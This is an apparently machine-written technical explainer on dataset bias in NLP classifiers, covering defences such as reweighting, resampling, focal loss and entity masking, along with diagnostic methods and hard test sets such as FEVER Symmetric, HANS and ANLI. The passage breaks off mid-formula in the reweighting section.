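# Reweighting, resampling, focal loss and entity masking as defences against dataset bias in text classifiers

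## What dataset bias is and where the four defences act

A text classifier assigns one of a few labels to a piece of text, such as toxic or harmless, or true or false. People train it on texts that already have the right label. A cue is a surface feature, such as a word, a name or the number of words two sentences share, that predicts the label in the training set but isn't what the classifier is meant to judge. Dataset bias is an association between cues and labels that comes from how people made the dataset. A classifier that relies on cues does well on test texts from the same source and badly on texts where the cues don't predict the label. The four defences add little computation and change only the training, not the model. Reweighting makes some examples count for more, resampling changes how often examples appear in training, focal loss gives less weight to examples the classifier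 already labels correctly with high confidence, and entity masking hides names in the input.

FEVER is a dataset for checking claims against Wikipedia. One of its claims is "Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life", which is refuted by a passage placing Williams in a Los Angeles street gang. Nobody could settle the matter from the claim alone. But when Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained the language model BERT on the claims without the evidence, it labelled 61.7% of them correctly, where guessing would get a third. Wording explains much of this. In the training set, 83% of claims containing "did not" are labelled "refutes". A classifier that relies on such wording is of little use as a fact checker. For example, the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" became false when she won one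 in July 2019, but a classifier that relies on "failed to" would give the same answer before and after her win.

### How training picks up a cue

For each training example, the classifier outputs a probability for every possible label, and a loss function turns these probabilities into a penalty. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of p, the probability the classifier gave the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 2.30 when p is 0.1. The training software then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this step over small batches of examples, usually for several passes through the data, without checking whether any feature is relevant to the task.

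The arithmetic is easier to see in a toy training set of 100 invented claims, each paired with a passage of evidence. Half the claims are labelled "refuted" and half "supported", and the cue is the phrase "did not".

| | Refuted | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim contains "did not" | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Claim lacks "did not" | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Each of the four inner cells is a group, made up of all the examples that share one label and one value of the cue. The four supported claims with "did not" are counterexamples because they contain the cue but lack the label it suggests. Eight of the 14 refuted claims without "did not" are about an invented footballer, Ana Ruiz, and no other claim mentions her.

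Suppose a classifier can see only whether a claim contains "did not". It starts at a probability of 0.5 for each label, with an average loss of 0.69. Under cross-entropy, each example pushes the classifier's score towards its own label with a force of 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives that label. At first, the 36 refuted claims with "did not" push towards "refuted" with a total force of 18, and the four counterexamples push back with a force of 2. The score moves until the forces cancel, which happens when the classifier gives "refuted" a probability of 0.9, because 36 × 0.1 = 4 × 0.9. This equals the share of refuted claims among those with the phrase. The absence of the phrase is also informative because 77% of the claims without it are supported. Using both facts, the classifier lowers its average loss to 0.46 and gets 82 of the 100 claims right without reading any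 evidence.

Training can settle for the cue even though a classifier that compared claim and evidence could bring the loss close to zero. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) shows how this happens in an artificial problem. A simple classifier was given one core feature that could separate the two classes almost without error, one cue that was less reliable but quicker to learn, and 1,200 features of pure noise. Under ordinary training, it used the cue for the majority of examples and the noise to memorise the minority that the cue got wrong. Its training loss was low, but it did badly on new examples from the minority groups. Something similar plausibly happens with text, because "did not" looks the same every time, while a passage can contradict a claim in many different ways. Once the phrase has raised the predicted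 probability of the correct label to 0.9 for 36 claims, those claims do little to make the classifier learn anything else.

A cue in the data still does not prove that a particular model uses it, and Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, treat the two questions separately. In the data, they call an attribute a and a label y spuriously correlated when P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y). In the toy set, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. The formula alone is too broad because it also covers legitimate cues, such as "terrible" in a negative film review, so someone has to judge which attributes are relevant to the task. To test whether a model relies on an attribute, they remove it from the text while preserving the meaning and check whether the prediction changes. Of ten suspect features in a standard inference dataset, BERT relied on nine and its successor RoBERTa on six. The features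 suggesting contradiction that affected BERT did not affect RoBERTa.

### The tasks and their datasets

Much of the work on these defences concerns natural language inference. The classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, the Stanford corpus of 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 online workers read photo captions and, for each one, wrote a sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the sample answers given were that there are animals outdoors, that some puppies are running to catch a stick, and that the pets are sitting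 on a couch. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used nearly the same method to build MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. Only five of the genres appear in the training set, so that researchers can test on "matched" genres the model has seen and "mismatched" ones it has not.

The method also produces the cues, because a worker who has to write a false sentence quickly can take the premise and insert "no" or "never".

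In fact verification, a claim takes the place of the hypothesis and retrieved evidence takes the place of the premise. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write claims from Wikipedia sentences and then alter them, for instance by negating them or swapping one entity for another. In a separate step, annotators labelled each of the 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and recorded the evidence for the first two labels. During trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without adding "not". The team redesigned the interface to highlight the word and discourage its use, but the strong negation cues in the finished dataset suggest that this was not enough.

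Classifiers in the 2017 Fake News Challenge read a headline and an article and decided whether the article agrees with the headline, disagrees with it, merely discusses it or is unrelated. The challenge had no labels for true and fake. In *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task*, Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues (2018) counted 75,385 headline-article pairs and examined the errors of the three best systems. Words such as "reports" and "allegedly" triggered the label "discuss", and shared vocabulary was enough for a system to label an unrelated article as related.

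A fake news detector judges whether a news item is real, often from its text alone, and can use a name as a cue. *Generalizing to the Future* (Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) studied posts from the Chinese platform Weibo. Of the items that mention Donald Trump, 97% from 2010 to 2017 are real, compared with only 33% from 2018. The first figure is based on 29 items, but the name was an excellent predictor for a classifier trained on them. The paper's English data came from GossipCop, a collection of fact-checked celebrity news.

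Relation extraction models can also rely on names. The classifier reads a sentence with two marked entities and decides how they are related. For example, from a sentence about a woman "born and reared in Baltimore", it should extract her city of birth. In *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2017) built TACRED from newswire and web text, with 106,264 examples, 41 relations and a "no relation" label. They already replaced both entities with placeholders for their type, to stop the model from tying its predictions to specific names. Stanford NLP, which hosts the dataset, now recommends a version with corrected labels.

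In toxicity detection, the cues are words for groups of people. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020) point out in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* that words such as "gay" and "woman" become cues because people so often use them in abuse. A filter trained on data with this pattern then censors comments in which people describe themselves. The CivilComments dataset contains 1.8 million comments from the platform Civil Comments, which made its archive public when it closed in 2017. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had at least ten people rate each comment for toxicity (*A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, 2023). Raters also marked 450,000 of the comments for the identities they mention (*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, 2019).

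*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three origins for these cues: the label produces the feature, a third factor produces both, or the selection of examples links them. SNLI and MNLI fit the first, since workers knew the label before they wrote the sentence. FEVER looks more like the second, because an annotator's decision to negate a claim led to both the "not" and, usually, the "refuted" label.

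### Class imbalance is a different problem

Class imbalance means that one or more labels are much rarer than the others, whatever the texts contain. In TACRED, 79.5% of the examples are labelled "no relation". In the Fake News Challenge, 72.8% of the pairs are labelled "unrelated" and 2.0% "disagree". Imbalance causes its own problems. For example, Hanselowski and colleagues calculated that a system that recognised unrelated pairs perfectly and answered "discuss" for everything else would have scored 0.833 on the challenge's metric, higher than the winning entry's 0.820.

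A dataset can be biased even when its classes are the same size. The three classes of MNLI each make up a third of the training data, yet Idrissi and colleagues found that 76.1% of the hypotheses containing "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" are contradictions. Other datasets have both bias and class imbalance. In the part of CivilComments that they used for training, 11.3% of all comments are toxic, compared with 16.4% of those that mention one of the listed identities and 7.9% of the rest. In FEVER, one in five training claims is labelled "refuted", compared with 83% of those containing "did not".

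The distinction matters because several of the defences began as remedies for rare labels. *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance* (Henning, Beluch and colleagues, 2022) covers repeating examples of the rare classes, dropping examples of the common ones, weighting the loss by inverse class frequency, and focal loss. Focal loss comes from image recognition. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, wanted to train detectors that check tens of thousands of locations in an image, nearly all of them empty background. Each easy background location adds only a little loss, but their total outweighs the loss from the few locations that contain an object. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (Rajič, Stresec and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to natural language inference, treating examples that follow a cue as the common class and counterexamples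 as the rare one.

The analogy with class imbalance is imperfect because labels are easy to count, but a dataset seldom has a column that marks which examples follow a cue. Weighting by class frequency changes nothing in the toy set because the classes are already equal in size, so the weights have to depend on the combination of label and cue.

### Where each defence acts

Reweighting changes how much each example contributes to the loss. If the loss of each of the four counterexamples is multiplied by nine, their total gradient away from "refuted" at the start of training is 18, which cancels the gradient towards it from the 36 other claims with "did not". A weight of about 3.3 on the 14 refuted claims without the phrase balances the labels in the second row. In the weighted data, the phrase then carries no information about the label, so the classifier has to use other features to lower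 its loss.

Resampling acts one step earlier, on which examples reach the classifier. Oversampling can present each counterexample nine times per pass, which has the same effect on average as a weight of nine. Subsampling cuts every group down to the size of the smallest, which leaves four claims in each, 16 in all, and discards the other 84.

Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. A larger γ reduces the influence of easy examples more. The classifier that has learned the cue gives "refuted" a probability of 0.9 whenever it sees "did not". With γ = 2, its loss on the 36 claims it gets right falls to 1% of the original value, while its loss on the four counterexamples falls only to 81%. The counterexamples' share of the total loss on these 40 claims rises from 71% to more than 99%. The method's main attraction is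 that nobody has to identify the cue beforehand.

Entity masking changes the text itself. Before classification, it would replace "Ana Ruiz" with a placeholder such as "person" in both the claim and the evidence. It would not affect "did not", which is not an entity, and deleting that phrase would reverse the claim's meaning.

### Why three of the four need counterexamples

All eight training claims about Ana Ruiz are refuted. Because there is no supported claim about her, neither positive weights nor oversampling can balance the labels. Subsampling could remove the correlation only by dropping all eight claims, along with anything else the classifier might learn from them. Focal loss reduces the claims' influence as the classifier grows confident, but each claim still trains it to associate her name with the refuted label. Only entity masking works here, because it removes her name instead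 of correcting the name's correlation with the label.

Real datasets come close to this extreme. Many classifiers trained on MNLI predict that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its own words. By that rule, "The secretary and the judge supported the lawyer" would entail "The secretary supported the judge". Rajič and colleagues found only about 250 counterexamples to this and two related shortcuts in all of MNLI. They also made explicit that focal loss assumes counterexamples stay hard and the model does not memorise them. Once the model has memorised them, p is high for them and focal loss discounts them too.

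Labelling errors make scarce counterexamples even less trustworthy, because a refuted claim with "did not" wrongly marked "supported" looks exactly like a counterexample. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 FEVER examples by hand and found four with the wrong label. At that rate, the 40 toy claims with "did not" would contain 0.7 errors on average, most of them among the four claims that reweighting multiplies by nine.

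## Finding the regularity and building a test on which it fails

Setting weights, balancing groups or masking names requires knowing what the cue is, and test data with the same cues as the training data cannot show whether a defence works. The work therefore starts with a four-step diagnosis. The next step is to choose a hard test, meaning test data on which relying on a known cue does not help the classifier.

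### Step 1: train on part of the input

When the input consists of two texts, the quickest check is to train a classifier on only one of them, such as the hypothesis without the premise or the claim without the evidence, and compare its accuracy with the share of the most common label. This is called a partial-input baseline. The label depends on how the two texts relate, so accuracy well above that share must come from cues in the remaining text or from general knowledge.

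In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly from the hypotheses alone, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it reached 53.9%, against 35.4%. BERT's 61.7% on FEVER from the claims alone looks even more worrying next to the results of classifiers that also saw the evidence. Schuster and colleagues list two of these, which scored 69.7% and 52.1%.

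General knowledge could explain some of this. BERT was trained on Wikipedia before FEVER, so it might use facts from that text to identify some false claims. To estimate how much such knowledge matters, Schuster and colleagues trained an older model, InferSent, on the claims twice. It reached 57.3% when it started with word representations learned from large amounts of other text, and 54.1% when it started with random ones, still far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Knowledge carried by the word representations therefore added about three points, and wording probably accounts for most of the remaining margin over guessing.

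Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested three inference datasets written by language models, and hypothesis-only classifiers did well on those too.

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a classifier given only the hypothesis cannot detect word overlap between the hypothesis and the premise. The method also does not work for single texts such as online comments, which have no second text to hide, so diagnosis for those starts with the next step.

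### Step 2: rank the phrases

A partial-input baseline shows that cues exist but not which ones. To find them, Schuster and colleagues ranked all two-word phrases in the FEVER claims by local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here w is a phrase and l a label. The first factor, p(w, l), is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are occurrences of w in a claim labelled l. Inside the logarithm, p(l | w) is the share of w's occurrences that have the label l, and p(l) is the share of that label overall. The logarithm is zero if these two shares are equal and grows as p(l | w) rises above p(l). The first factor gives more weight to common phrases.

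In the toy set of 100 claims from the previous section, 50% of the claims are refuted. The phrase "did not" occurs in 40 claims, of which 36 (90%) are refuted. Counting each claim once, its LMI with the refuted label is 0.36 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.21. The name Ana Ruiz occurs in eight claims, all of them refuted, so its LMI is 0.08 × ln(1 / 0.5) = 0.06. The name predicts the label perfectly, but "did not" ranks higher because it occurs in many more claims. Ranking by p(l | w) alone would reverse the order, and in a real dataset it would fill the top of the list with phrases that occur only once or twice.

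These are some of the highest-ranked phrases for the label "refutes" in FEVER, with LMI in millionths:

| Phrase | LMI, training set | Share labelled "refutes", training set | Share labelled "refutes", development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 721 | 90% | 96% |
| does not | 680 | 78% | 68% |
| refused to | 638 | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 613 | 88% | 96% |
| only ever | 526 | 86% | 82% |
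| to be | 438 | 50% | 65% |
| unable to | 369 | 88% | 95% |

About 20.5% of the training claims are refuted, so the logarithm in the LMI for "did not" is ln(0.83 / 0.205), or 1.40. An LMI of 0.001478 then means that roughly one in every 950 phrase occurrences is a "did not" in a refuted claim. Researchers test on the development set because the official test labels are secret. The last column shows that this set has the same cues, which is why an ordinary test set hides the problem.

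Someone still has to read the ranked list. "To be" ranks above "unable to" because it is common, although only half of the claims containing it are refuted. The cues for "supports" are also less stable. Claims containing "American actor" have that label 79% of the time in the training set and 45% in the development set, partly because supported claims make up 55% of the training set and a third of the development set.

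Gururangan and colleagues ranked single words by the logarithm alone, known as pointwise mutual information, after adding 100 to every count so that rare words would not dominate. In SNLI, the top words for entailment include "outdoors" and "animal". Both appear in the sample answer about the two dogs, which may have led the crowd workers to use them. "Nobody", "no" and "cat" point to contradiction, "cat" probably because so many of the photos show dogs. A hypothesis's length and its overlap with the premise are also cues. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens, counting both words and punctuation marks, are neutral, and 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

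### Step 3: count the labels with and without the cue

Once there is a suspect, a simple table shows how strong the association is and how many counterexamples the training set has. Idrissi and colleagues give the counts for MNLI, where the cue is the presence of "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" in the hypothesis:

| | No negation word | Negation word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 (30.0%) | 11,158 (76.1%) | 68,656 |
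| Entailment | 67,376 (35.2%) | 1,521 (10.4%) | 68,897 |
| Neutral | 66,630 (34.8%) | 1,992 (13.6%) | 68,622 |
| Total | 191,504 | 14,671 | 206,175 |

The association is strong, but only 7% of the hypotheses contain one of the four words. A classifier that used only these words would predict "contradiction" when one was present and "entailment" otherwise, and would be right 38% of the time. FastText got 54% from the hypotheses, so most of its advantage over guessing must come from other cues, which balancing the table for negation would not remove.

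In CivilComments, by contrast, the cue is weak but affects many examples. Of the 269,038 training comments, 108,121 mention one of the listed identities. Such a mention roughly doubles the chance that a comment is toxic, but 90,337 of these comments are not toxic and so are counterexamples to the cue. MNLI has only 3,513 counterexamples, which are hypotheses that contain a negation word but are not contradictions.

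### Step 4: check that the model uses the cue

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model trained on both premise and hypothesis relies on cues in the hypothesis. They picked SNLI pairs that a simple model had labelled correctly, mostly from cues, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one pair, the premise describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the new premise, she rides the ox through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. A model that relied on the hypothesis would give the same label as before.

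RoBERTa, trained on full pairs, labelled 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs correctly, compared with 91% of the ordinary test set. It was right on at least 76% of pairs for five of the six kinds of label change, but on only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. So the model used the premise in most cases, but not reliably. Some of the gap may also arise because the edited pairs are harder in other ways. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the test with more tasks and datasets and found that some models rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data. Each model therefore has to be checked separately.

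UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates everything from the search for cues to this last check. The language model GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "premise and hypothesis share more than two words". It must write each pattern as a line of Python code that is true or false for any example. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description. For MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the system removed duplicates and faulty code.

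The system next tests, for every rule and label, whether the label is more common when the rule is true. It corrects for the large number of tests and repeats each test on examples it had set aside. It also requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5. This is the odds of the label when the rule is true divided by the odds when it is false. For the four negation words in the MNLI table above, the odds ratio would be (11,158 / 3,513) / (57,498 / 134,006), or 7.4. The system then scores the remaining rules and keeps the top ten. Three of these link shared words to entailment, six link negations and absolute terms such as "always" to contradiction, and one links long hypotheses to the neutral label.

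A broader rule for the cue can cover many more examples but predict the label less reliably. UNMASK's negation rule lists 21 words, including "not" and contractions such as "don't", while Idrissi and colleagues used only four words. UNMASK's rule covers 32% of contradictions, about twice as many as the four-word list, but only 53% of the hypotheses it picks out are contradictions, compared with 76% for the shorter list.

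To find out whether a model uses a rule, UNMASK first checks whether the model predicts the cue's label more often on counterexamples than on examples without the cue. All ten rules passed this screening for both BERT and RoBERTa. GPT-4o then rewrites examples so that the rule becomes false while the correct label stays the same. Running the code confirms the first condition, and Qwen3-32B judges the second without seeing the intended label. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits from two datasets and found the label intact in 94. The model counts as using the cue if the edits lower its probability for the cue's label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

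Among the nine cues that BERT used by this standard, the drop was largest for the rule about sharing more than two words, at 15 points. The one cue that neither model seemed to use combines "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. It also had the highest odds ratio, at 10, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as a sign that a strong association in the data need not affect the model. The evidence for this is weak, because the test included only 27 examples, compared with 421 for negation in general. Removing the cue lowered the probability by 7.4 points, nearly as much as the 7.9 for negation, but with so few examples an effect of the size observed in BERT would have reached significance only about a third of the time.

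On film reviews, UNMASK found ten suspicious word lists in each of two datasets, with entries such as "terrible" and "superb". Five lists in one dataset and eight in the other occurred often enough to test. BERT used none of them, and the test edits changed its probabilities by less than one point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because these words are legitimate cues. When an edit preserves the sentiment, the remaining text still supports the same answer.

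However, the edit test does not always separate legitimate cues from accidental ones. On CivilComments, the rule with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which most people would consider a legitimate sign of toxicity. Removing them cut BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points.

Three other weaknesses affect the results. Each cue has to be expressible in a line of code, which excludes style and topic. Edits often remove several cues at once, so the measured drop can overstate the effect of any one cue. Edits can also leave the real cue in place. In one MNLI example, the hypothesis said that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. In the accepted edit, they "cannot" use it because the style is "unknown". This satisfies the rule, which does not list "cannot", but the sentence still contains a negation.

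### Hard subsets of an existing test set

The easiest way to build a hard test is to reuse the partial-input classifier from step 1. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI and MNLI test sets into "easy" examples, which fastText labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They then evaluated three strong models of the time that took both sentences as input. The best of them scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. For MNLI the figures were 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%. Later models lost less accuracy on the hard part. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained RoBERTa on several datasets together, and it scored 92.6% on SNLI and 84.7% on its hard part.

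This disables the hypothesis cues that fastText can detect. It leaves cues that involve both sentences, such as shared words, and cues that only a stronger classifier can detect. RoBERTa trained on hypotheses alone gets 71% of SNLI right, four points more than fastText, so at least some hard examples must still be solvable without the premise.

Some examples also land in the hard subset by chance, although nothing in them would mislead a model. If a hypothesis contains no cue, fastText can only guess, and with three labels it will guess wrong about two times in three. *HypoNLI* (2020) avoids such examples by selecting ones whose phrases point to the wrong label. One is the hypothesis "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat". The premise, about a bare-chested man, makes it true, although 83% of the training hypotheses with "no" are contradictions and 82% of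 those with "his way" are neutral.

Both kinds of selection reverse the cue instead of making it uninformative. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing all contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which creates a new cue. A model that had learned to avoid "contradiction" whenever it saw "no" would score well on such a subset by relying on that cue.

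### The FEVER Symmetric set

Schuster and colleagues made the cue uninformative by writing new text. They took a claim and its evidence from FEVER and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that have the same relation to each other but state the opposite facts. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs. One of their examples starts from a refuted claim about the basketball player Magic Johnson:

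| | Evidence: "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons." | Evidence: "He played for the Giants and no other team." |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers." | Refuted (original pair) | Supported |
| Claim: "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers." | Supported | Refuted |

Every claim now appears once with each label, and so does every piece of evidence. A classifier that sees only one of the two texts gets exactly half the pairs right, whatever words it relies on. Relying on general knowledge also fails, because the correct answer for the right-hand column follows from evidence that is false in the real world.

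The full set has 956 pairs built from 239 originals. Two people labelled 285 of them and agreed with the intended label in 94% of cases. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on the supported and refuted claims of the FEVER development set to 58.3% on the new pairs. Two other models fell to 58.7% and 55.9%.

These results leave out the original pairs, so a classifier that relies only on the claim, and gets the original pair right, would score one in three rather than one in two. It gets the original claim wrong when the evidence changes, and it gets the new claim right in one of its two pairings. BERT scored 58%, which is far from reliable but shows that it made some use of the evidence.

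The set is small, so results vary between training runs. In their code repository, Schuster, Shah and colleagues report that five runs of ordinary BERT averaged 57.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The repository also has a later version of the set, with 708 pairs for development and 712 for testing, so that researchers can tune a method without using the test pairs.

The crossing does not remove cues that involve both texts. In the Magic Johnson example, a classifier could get all four pairs right without understanding any of them by labelling a pair "refuted" whenever exactly one of the two texts contains a negation. The set also has no examples labelled "not enough information".

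### HANS

That kind of cue is the subject of HANS, a test set for inference that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built around three shortcuts. Each shortcut leads a model to answer "entailment" when it should not:

| Shortcut | The premise supposedly entails ... | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
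| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete clause or phrase within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

In MNLI, all three shortcuts usually give the right label where they apply. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that follow the first shortcut and 261 that contradict it. The ratio is even more lopsided for the second (1,274 to 72) and the third (1,004 to 58). About half of the 261 counterexamples have a negation only in the premise, as when the premise "I don't care" is paired with the hypothesis "I care". A model could learn these as a special case and keep the shortcut.

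They wrote ten sentence templates for each shortcut, five where it gives the right answer and five where it does not, and filled each template with 1,000 combinations of words. To keep the test fair, they avoided implausible sentences and used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. Half of the resulting 30,000 pairs are entailments, so a model that always follows the shortcut scores 50%. The informative number is therefore the accuracy on the non-entailment half.

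Four models trained on MNLI got nearly all the entailments right but mostly scored below 10% on the non-entailments. BERT got 39% right where the premise joined two nouns with "and", but 0% where the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. Online workers averaged 76%, with similar accuracy on both labels, so difficult sentences alone don't explain why the models failed on only one label.

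HANS scores vary a lot between studies. Ravuru and Srivastava got 52.4% overall with ordinary BERT. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) reports 61.1% with a model of the same size trained on the same dataset. A gain of a few points over another study's baseline is therefore weak evidence that a method helps.

A high score on HANS does not prove understanding, because a model can learn the templates. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built from the same templates to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS. When they left some templates out of the added data, BERT did well on several of the missing templates but scored 0% on passive sentences labelled "entailment", probably because every passive sentence in the added examples was labelled "non-entailment". HANS also does not test whether a model relies on cues within the hypothesis, such as negation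 words, and it merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label.

Other tests also target shared words. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier set of stress tests for inference that adds "and true is true" to existing hypotheses, which reduces the overlap without changing the label. Utama and colleagues use PAWS to test whether models can tell if two questions mean the same thing. The questions in each PAWS pair share most of their words but usually differ in meaning, and models trained on ordinary question pairs do worse than guessing on them.

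### Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues had people search for a model's weaknesses, whereas all the tests so far start from a cue that somebody has already identified. They built their dataset, ANLI, in three rounds, training a stronger model on the new data between rounds. Online workers received a short passage and a label and tried to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the current model would misclassify. They saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other workers checked the successful attempts, and only confirmed errors went into the test sets, which have 3,200 examples in total.

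Because of this selection, the BERT model that the workers attacked in the first round scores 0% on that round's test set. In the second and third rounds, the workers attacked several versions of RoBERTa, and models of that kind scored about 20%, well below the 33% expected from guessing. A newly trained model has an advantage over the one that the workers attacked, so a higher score is weak evidence that it relies less on cues.

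ANLI also has cues of its own. RoBERTa trained on all available data, including ANLI's training set, scored 48.9% and 44.4% on the second and third rounds, while a version that saw only hypotheses scored 46.3% and 42.8%. Nie and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that the test is difficult. But the hypothesis-only scores are also well above chance, which they attribute to habits such as using more negation in contradictions. The cues are not simply those of the older datasets, since a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored no more than 33% in any round.

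A low score on ANLI is hard to interpret because it can have many causes. In a sample of 1,500 development examples, 58% required outside facts or several steps of reasoning, and 27% involved numbers or dates. A defence that removed a model's reliance on negation words might not change the model's score.

### Transfer to another dataset

Testing on another existing dataset requires no new examples and no knowledge of the cue, but it works only if the cue is absent or different there. The "mismatched" part of MNLI covers new genres but still has cues in its hypotheses, since fastText labels 52.3% of its examples correctly without the premise, almost as many as the 53.9% in the matched part. SNLI is also too similar to MNLI. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT trained on MNLI dropped only from 84.6% to 80.1% when tested on SNLI, while its overall score on HANS was close to the 50%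 that a model would get by always answering "entailment".

The partial-input baseline can show in advance whether a transfer test is worthwhile. If a hypothesis-only classifier trained on the first dataset also does well on the second, the two datasets share cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* found this pattern among datasets written by different language models. Classifiers trained on one did much better on the others than on SNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses. Text from one language model is therefore a poor hard test for a classifier trained on text from another.

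### Worst-group accuracy

The last method keeps the ordinary test set and changes only the scoring. Researchers divide the test examples into groups by label and cue, as in the MNLI table, calculate the accuracy within each group, and report the lowest. In the toy set, the classifier that saw only "did not" got 82% of the claims right. But it labelled every claim with the phrase as refuted, so it got all the supported claims with the phrase wrong, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

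Ravuru and Srivastava formed 16 groups in CivilComments by pairing each of two labels with each of eight identities. BERT classified 92.6% of all comments correctly, but only 59.0% of those in its worst group.

Unlike accuracy on a hard subset, worst-group accuracy treats both directions of a cue alike, because reversing the cue would only change which group is the worst. But it requires a record of the cue for every test example, and it does not account for cues that were not used to define the groups. It is also unstable when the worst group is small. In the MNLI development set, the most difficult group consists of 87 neutral pairs with a negation word, so a single example changes the accuracy by more than one percentage point. Three of the methods that Ravuru and Srivastava compared on RoBERTa tied at 77.01% because each got an average of 67 of the 87 pairs right.

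The worst group can also reflect class imbalance instead of the cue. If a model used identity words as a sign of toxicity, its typical mistake would be to flag harmless comments that mention an identity. But the worst group for ordinary training on CivilComments was toxic comments that mention Christians, which the model too often labelled non-toxic. Toxic comments are rare in the training set, and a model that favours the common label will miss them whether or not it uses identity words.

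## Reweighting examples by the cues they contain

A ranked list of phrases shows which cues the weights should balance. For a single phrase, as in the toy set, simple arithmetic gives the weights. But a real claim contains many phrases and can have only one weight, so Schuster and colleagues computed the weights of the FEVER claims before training, taking all the phrases into account together.

### From phrases to weights

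Every training claim i starts with a weight of 1 and receives an extra weight α_i, which cannot be negative. The bias of a phrase w towards a label c is that label's share of the total weight of all claims containing w:

b(w, c) = [sum of (1 + α_i) over claims with w and label c] / [sum of (1 + α_i) over all claims with w]

If all the extra weights are zero, this is the ordinary share, such as 0.83 for "did not" and "refutes". The method then searches for the extra weights that minimise

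Σ_w max_c b(w, c) + λ‖α‖

For each phrase, max_c picks out the label with the largest share. FEVER has three labels, so this share cannot fall below one third, which it reaches when all three labels have equal weight. The second term, ‖α‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared extra weights, and the constant λ sets how strongly the method avoids large ones. Training then minimises

Σ_i (1 + α_i) × L_i

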